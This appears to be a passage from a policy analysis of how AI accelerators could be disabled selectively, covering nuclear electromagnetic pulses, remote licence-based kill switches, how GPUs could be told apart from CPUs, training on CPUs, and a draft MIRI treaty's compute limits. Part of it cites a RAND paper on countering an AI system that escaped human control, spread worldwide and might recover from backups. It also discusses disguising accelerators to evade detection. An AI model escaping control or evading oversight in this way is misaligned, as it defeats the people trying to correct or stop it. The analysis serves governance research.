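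A strike could still disrupt the local power supply. If a campus suddenly stops drawing a gigawatt, grid operators have to cut generation within seconds. Some campuses have their own power stations, which makes the disruption easier to contain, but others share lines and substations with nearby towns.

Owners also have reasons to spread their accelerators out. According to EnterpriseAM, the UAE is considering splitting its planned five-gigawatt campus among sites around the country to make it harder for an enemy to disrupt. That could protect the AI services, but it would probably put some of the accelerators closer to homes and other businesses. A country that expects an attack has to choose between making its accelerators easy to separate from civilian life and making them hard to destroy. The UAE seems to be leaning towards the second, though it hasn't settled the plan and doesn't expect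 to change Stargate UAE, which is already under construction.

An attack limited to campuses would also miss many accelerators, including those in cloud regions, universities, trading firms and weather centres. An eight-GPU server fits in an ordinary rack, and many hospitals and companies have space for one. Graphics cards in scanners and workstations would survive too. Even if attacks destroyed 95% of the 20 million accelerators delivered by late 2025, the remaining million would be five times as many as Colossus had in March 2025. Training one large model across them would be difficult because they would be scattered among thousands of owners and connected by slow links.

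The surviving accelerators would be valuable to civilians. A few thousand in cloud regions could keep shared radiotherapy planning going, and MeteoSwiss could continue forecasting on its own 168. Governments would have to reserve some of the remaining capacity for such uses, because AI companies would offer far more money for it than a hospital could.

An attacker who wanted to end all large-scale AI work would consider the strike a failure if other computers survived. To destroy those with bombs, the attacker would have to hit cloud regions like the ones in Bahrain and the UAE, and then universities, company offices and hospital server rooms.

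## Whether a strike could select chips by type

An attacker who wanted to spare banks and hospitals whose computers share buildings with accelerators would need a way to disable accelerators wherever they were without damaging other chips. An electromagnetic pulse can't do this, because its effects don't depend on what a chip computes. A switch built into each accelerator could, but most existing accelerators don't have one. The imaginary machines in the "melt all GPUs" example would have to identify GPUs by a definition that chip designers couldn't evade.

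### Electromagnetic pulses

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers whether the United States could use such pulses as a last resort against an AI system that had escaped human control and spread around the world.

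The fastest part of the pulse does the most harm to electronics, because it creates a voltage in any conductor. The field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, so a piece of metal one centimetre long picks up about 500 volts, which can be enough to ruin small components connected to it. Longer wires pick up more energy. The damage also depends on which way the wires point, what shields them and whether the device is switched on.

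None of this distinguishes GPUs from CPUs. In an accelerator server, the two share a power supply and often a circuit board, so a surge that reaches one can easily reach the other. Vermeer notes that the wave can also disturb some systems directly if its frequencies overlap with their clock speeds. That wouldn't help an attacker target one type either, because both run at a billion or more cycles a second.

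The pulse might even do more damage to the chips an attacker wanted to spare. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the field to a tenth, while brick and concrete reduce it less. Vermeer thinks the design of large computing facilities may shield them especially well. A clinic PC that sits by a window and is plugged into a long network cable could be more exposed than an accelerator in a metal-clad hall. It is very uncertain how much would fail in practice, and Vermeer sees no way to find out without setting off a real pulse.

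The area is also far too large for a selective attack. One detonation could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field would exceed three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of South Korea. An area that size can contain tens of millions of people, along with their hospitals, banks and water pumps. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land at that strength would take about 150 detonations.

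A slower part of the pulse could damage the electricity grid, even where the chips survived. Vermeer expects "massive collateral damage" and thinks the option could make sense only if an AI system threatened the survival of the US government or humanity. Even then, the attack would have to weaken the AI system more than it weakened people's ability to fight back, and the system might recover from backups. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear war.

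The smaller, non-nuclear pulses that Critch suggested would have the same problem over a smaller area. In *voyantvoid's shortform*, the online commenter voyantvoid asks whether accelerators could be modified in advance to be more vulnerable to a pulse. That might let an attacker use a weaker pulse, but somebody would have to modify millions of chips, and their owners would have good reason to undo the change. Anyone with that much access to the chips could install an off switch instead.

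### Switching chips off remotely

In one proposed design, an accelerator works only while it has a valid licence, a digitally signed message that its owner can't forge. Each licence allows a certain amount of computing, after which the chip stops until it receives a new one. A regulator could therefore disable the chip by refusing to issue another licence.

This would be much more selective than a bomb or an electromagnetic pulse. The CPU in the same server would keep running and the files would stay on the disks. The regulator could exempt a radiotherapy server if it knew which chips the server contained. It could also turn everything back on if it had made a mistake.

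The technology to deactivate chips remotely isn't ready. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, lists remote deactivation as one possible means of enforcement. It cites a 2024 estimate that controls of this general kind would take two to five years to develop if they had to withstand a government that wanted to cheat but feared getting caught. Less secure versions might take only months. As of November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since that estimate.

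Legislators have so far focused on locating chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 to catch smugglers, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips that American companies export. As introduced, the bill did not require a remote off switch, though Bill Foster, a congressman who supported it, had said he also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

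Nvidia has argued strongly against building kill switches into chips because hackers or hostile governments could use them too. This is a serious objection for a hospital, since someone with a stolen signing key could disable the accelerators it relies on. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional software that lets customers track where their chips are, starting with its Blackwell generation.

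The bill covers chips that US export rules restrict, including most of the recent data-centre accelerators and a few of the fastest gaming cards, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090. Most of the world's 200 million or so graphics cards are too slow to qualify, including many in office workstations. A switch-off limited to the same chips would therefore be close to a narrow loss.

Accelerators already in use are harder to include. Some would need a software update that their owners could refuse to install, and others would need new parts. Scher and colleagues think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years, but only if governments already knew where the chips were.

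If every accelerator sold after 2025 had a switch and the world's AI computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the older chips would provide only 16% of it after two years. But if none had worn out, they would still amount to about 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly 100 times what Colossus had in March 2025. Scher and colleagues make the same point about monitoring, arguing that the danger comes from how many chips remain outside the system, however small their share of the total.

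### Recognising a GPU

Yudkowsky's imaginary machines would have to inspect any hardware they found to identify the GPUs. One participant in the November 2021 online discussion gave reasons to doubt that such narrow targeting would work.

The participant said that destroying every computer would stop AGI development indefinitely. The more computers an attacker destroys, the more AI development slows, but the more the economy suffers too, because people use those computers to run supply chains and do other useful work. An attacker who wants to limit the harm therefore has a reason to destroy only GPUs.

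However, CPUs can do much of the same work, so AI developers could switch to them. The participant recalled research from about five years earlier in which a group of CPUs had competed with the GPUs of the time, but warned that the researchers worked for Intel, which sells CPUs. Chip designers could also work out which features the machines used to identify accelerators and build one that passed for a CPU. To prevent this, the machines might have to destroy many more of the chips already in use.

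If all of that is right, a strike that spared most of the economy wouldn't stop AI for long, and one broad enough to stop it would do the economic damage the attacker had hoped to avoid.

Another participant accepted that further steps might be necessary but pointed out that anyone with machines this capable could take them. This addresses the worry that AI development would restart, but it doesn't help the economy if the further steps involve destroying more kinds of chip.

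Another possibility is that the machines would destroy any computer that could do more than 10¹⁵ calculations a second. The effect would depend heavily on what they counted as one computer. An H100 does about 990 trillion calculations a second in the 16-bit format often used for AI, so a limit on single chips would narrowly spare it. If the limit applied to whole networks, about 110 ordinary servers could exceed it together, even with 2019 processors that have no AI circuits, and the machines would destroy the main computers of several weather services.

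Looking for particular parts would work better, at least at first. Scher and colleagues say that factory inspectors could tell today's AI chips from phone chips by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. These parts also make the chips fast, so a designer who left them out to avoid detection would get a slower accelerator.

A strike that targeted only chips with high-bandwidth memory would still miss gaming cards, which use a different kind of memory. It might also destroy a server CPU that Intel has sold with high-bandwidth memory. Designers would not need a very clever disguise for matrix circuits either, because Intel has been putting them inside ordinary server CPUs since 2023.

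### Training AI on CPUs

How much AI development could continue without GPUs depends on how much slower CPUs are. In a 2022 exchange about the same example, one person called destroying all GPUs a stalling tactic because CPUs and AI methods would keep improving. CPUs could already run models that had been among the best less than ten years earlier. Researchers might also learn to train sparse networks, whose numbers are mostly zeros that a CPU can skip.

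The person who replied said a GPU was about 20 times better for training. The cost of reaching a given level of performance had been halving about every 16 months, so closing the gap would take about six years at that rate. But GPUs had made much of that progress possible, both by getting faster and by letting researchers try more ideas. Without them progress would slow sharply, so catching up might take decades. They also doubted that sparse training would help, because attempts to make it work had been disappointing.

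The twentyfold estimate needs updating, because both kinds of chip have changed. A processor's maximum speed is its number of cores, multiplied by the calculations each core does per clock cycle and the number of cycles per second. For a 56-core Intel processor from 2023, that is

*56 × 1,024 × 2 billion ≈ 115 trillion calculations a second*.

Nvidia's B200, which is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, does roughly 2,500 trillion calculations per second, or 22 times as many. The table compares it with three server CPUs. The last column is for a hypothetical 100,000 servers with two of the CPUs each, running at 30% of their maximum speed on a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, about the size of the largest known run in 2025.

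| CPU | Matrix units | Maximum speed, trillion calculations a second | How many times faster a B200 is | Time for the training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD, 64 cores, 2019 | No | 4.6 | About 540 | 57 years |
| Intel, 56 cores, 2023 | Yes | 115 | About 22 | 2.3 years |
| Intel, 128 cores, 2024 | Yes | 262 | About 9 | 1 year |

These times are probably optimistic for the CPUs. Ordinary servers have much slower connections than AI servers, so they would spend more time waiting for one another's results. GPUs can also train roughly twice as fast by using an 8-bit format that these CPUs lack. Nobody has trained a model this large on CPUs, so the 30% is a guess.

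Even so, the table supports the 2021 argument better than the evidence available at the time did. For CPUs without matrix units, a factor of 20 is now far too low, and training the largest models on them would be hopeless. For newer Intel CPUs, 20 is about right or a little high. Those CPUs would survive a narrow or middle loss, and a determined company or government that could gather enough of them might still train a very large model in a few years. An attacker who wanted to prevent that would have to destroy those CPUs too, which would also take down the websites and databases they run.

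Older hardware could still train smaller models. The same 100,000 servers with 2019 processors could do 10²⁴ calculations in about six weeks. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times as many calculations. Losing every GPU would slow AI development enormously, but it wouldn't return the field to where it was before GPUs, because researchers would keep what they had learned about training.

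### Selecting chips from an inventory

Scher and colleagues write that there "isn't a bright line" between AI chips and others, so the draft MIRI treaty mostly avoids relying on one. It instead limits the total computing power anyone can gather outside monitored sites to 16 H100-equivalents. The limit applies whether the chips share a building, have fast links between them or simply work on the same job. A single rack of Nvidia's newest equipment can exceed it, and every supercomputer does.

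Governments would have 120 days to find clusters above the limit and either move them to declared sites or declare their existing sites. They could use sales records, electricity use, inspections and interviews with technicians. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

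The figure of 16 H100s is based on how long illegal training would take. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum 8-bit speed would reach 10²² calculations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years.

One reader objected that a limit of 16 chips was too strict, because at 16-bit speeds they would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of 2025. The reader suggested 64 instead. One of the draft's writers replied that the relevant comparison was with the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ calculations. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that better training methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, within six years a run of 10²⁴ calculations could match a 2025 run of 5 × 10²⁶. The treaty would therefore also restrict research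 into better methods, which its writers call unfortunate but necessary.

Most of the services that a strike would interrupt could continue, some of them under inspection.

| Use | What the draft treaty would mean |
|---|---|
| Graphics card in a PC or scanner | Too small to count |
| Hospital server with eight H100s | Below the limit, unless linked to enough other chips |
| Hospital server with eight B200s | Above the limit, at about 20 H100-equivalents, but could keep working at a monitored site |
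| Swiss weather forecasts on 168 GPUs | Continue at a monitored site |
| Existing chatbots | Continue on monitored chips |
| Training a weather model like GraphCast | Close to the level that needs approval |
| Training a new chatbot as large as DeepSeek-V3 | Banned |

The GraphCast entry assumes that the 32 TPUs used to train it ran at half their maximum speed for four weeks, or about 10²² calculations. The draft also allows exceptions for driverless cars, medical technology and other uses that its technical body considers safe.

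Monitoring would cause some disruption. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve each training run above 10²² FLOP in person. If they couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to turn it off. They could sometimes reduce that risk by limiting the connections between chips, because running a finished model requires much less data to pass between them than training does. A dispute might stop a weather centre's work for a day, but the centre would keep its GPUs, which a strike could destroy.

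The draft asks governments to avoid keeping AI chips at the same sites as unrelated computers. Separating them would also make it easier to disable the AI chips without affecting anything else. But Scher and colleagues concede that mixed sites are common and that separating the hardware may be more trouble than inspecting it in place.

An inventory is reliable only for countries that cooperate. The treaty would deny AI chips to countries that stayed out. Its members would first use diplomacy and sanctions against anyone who tried to build superintelligence. If those failed, members could take stronger action to disrupt the project, possibly without knowing exactly which chips it used or what else ran beside them.
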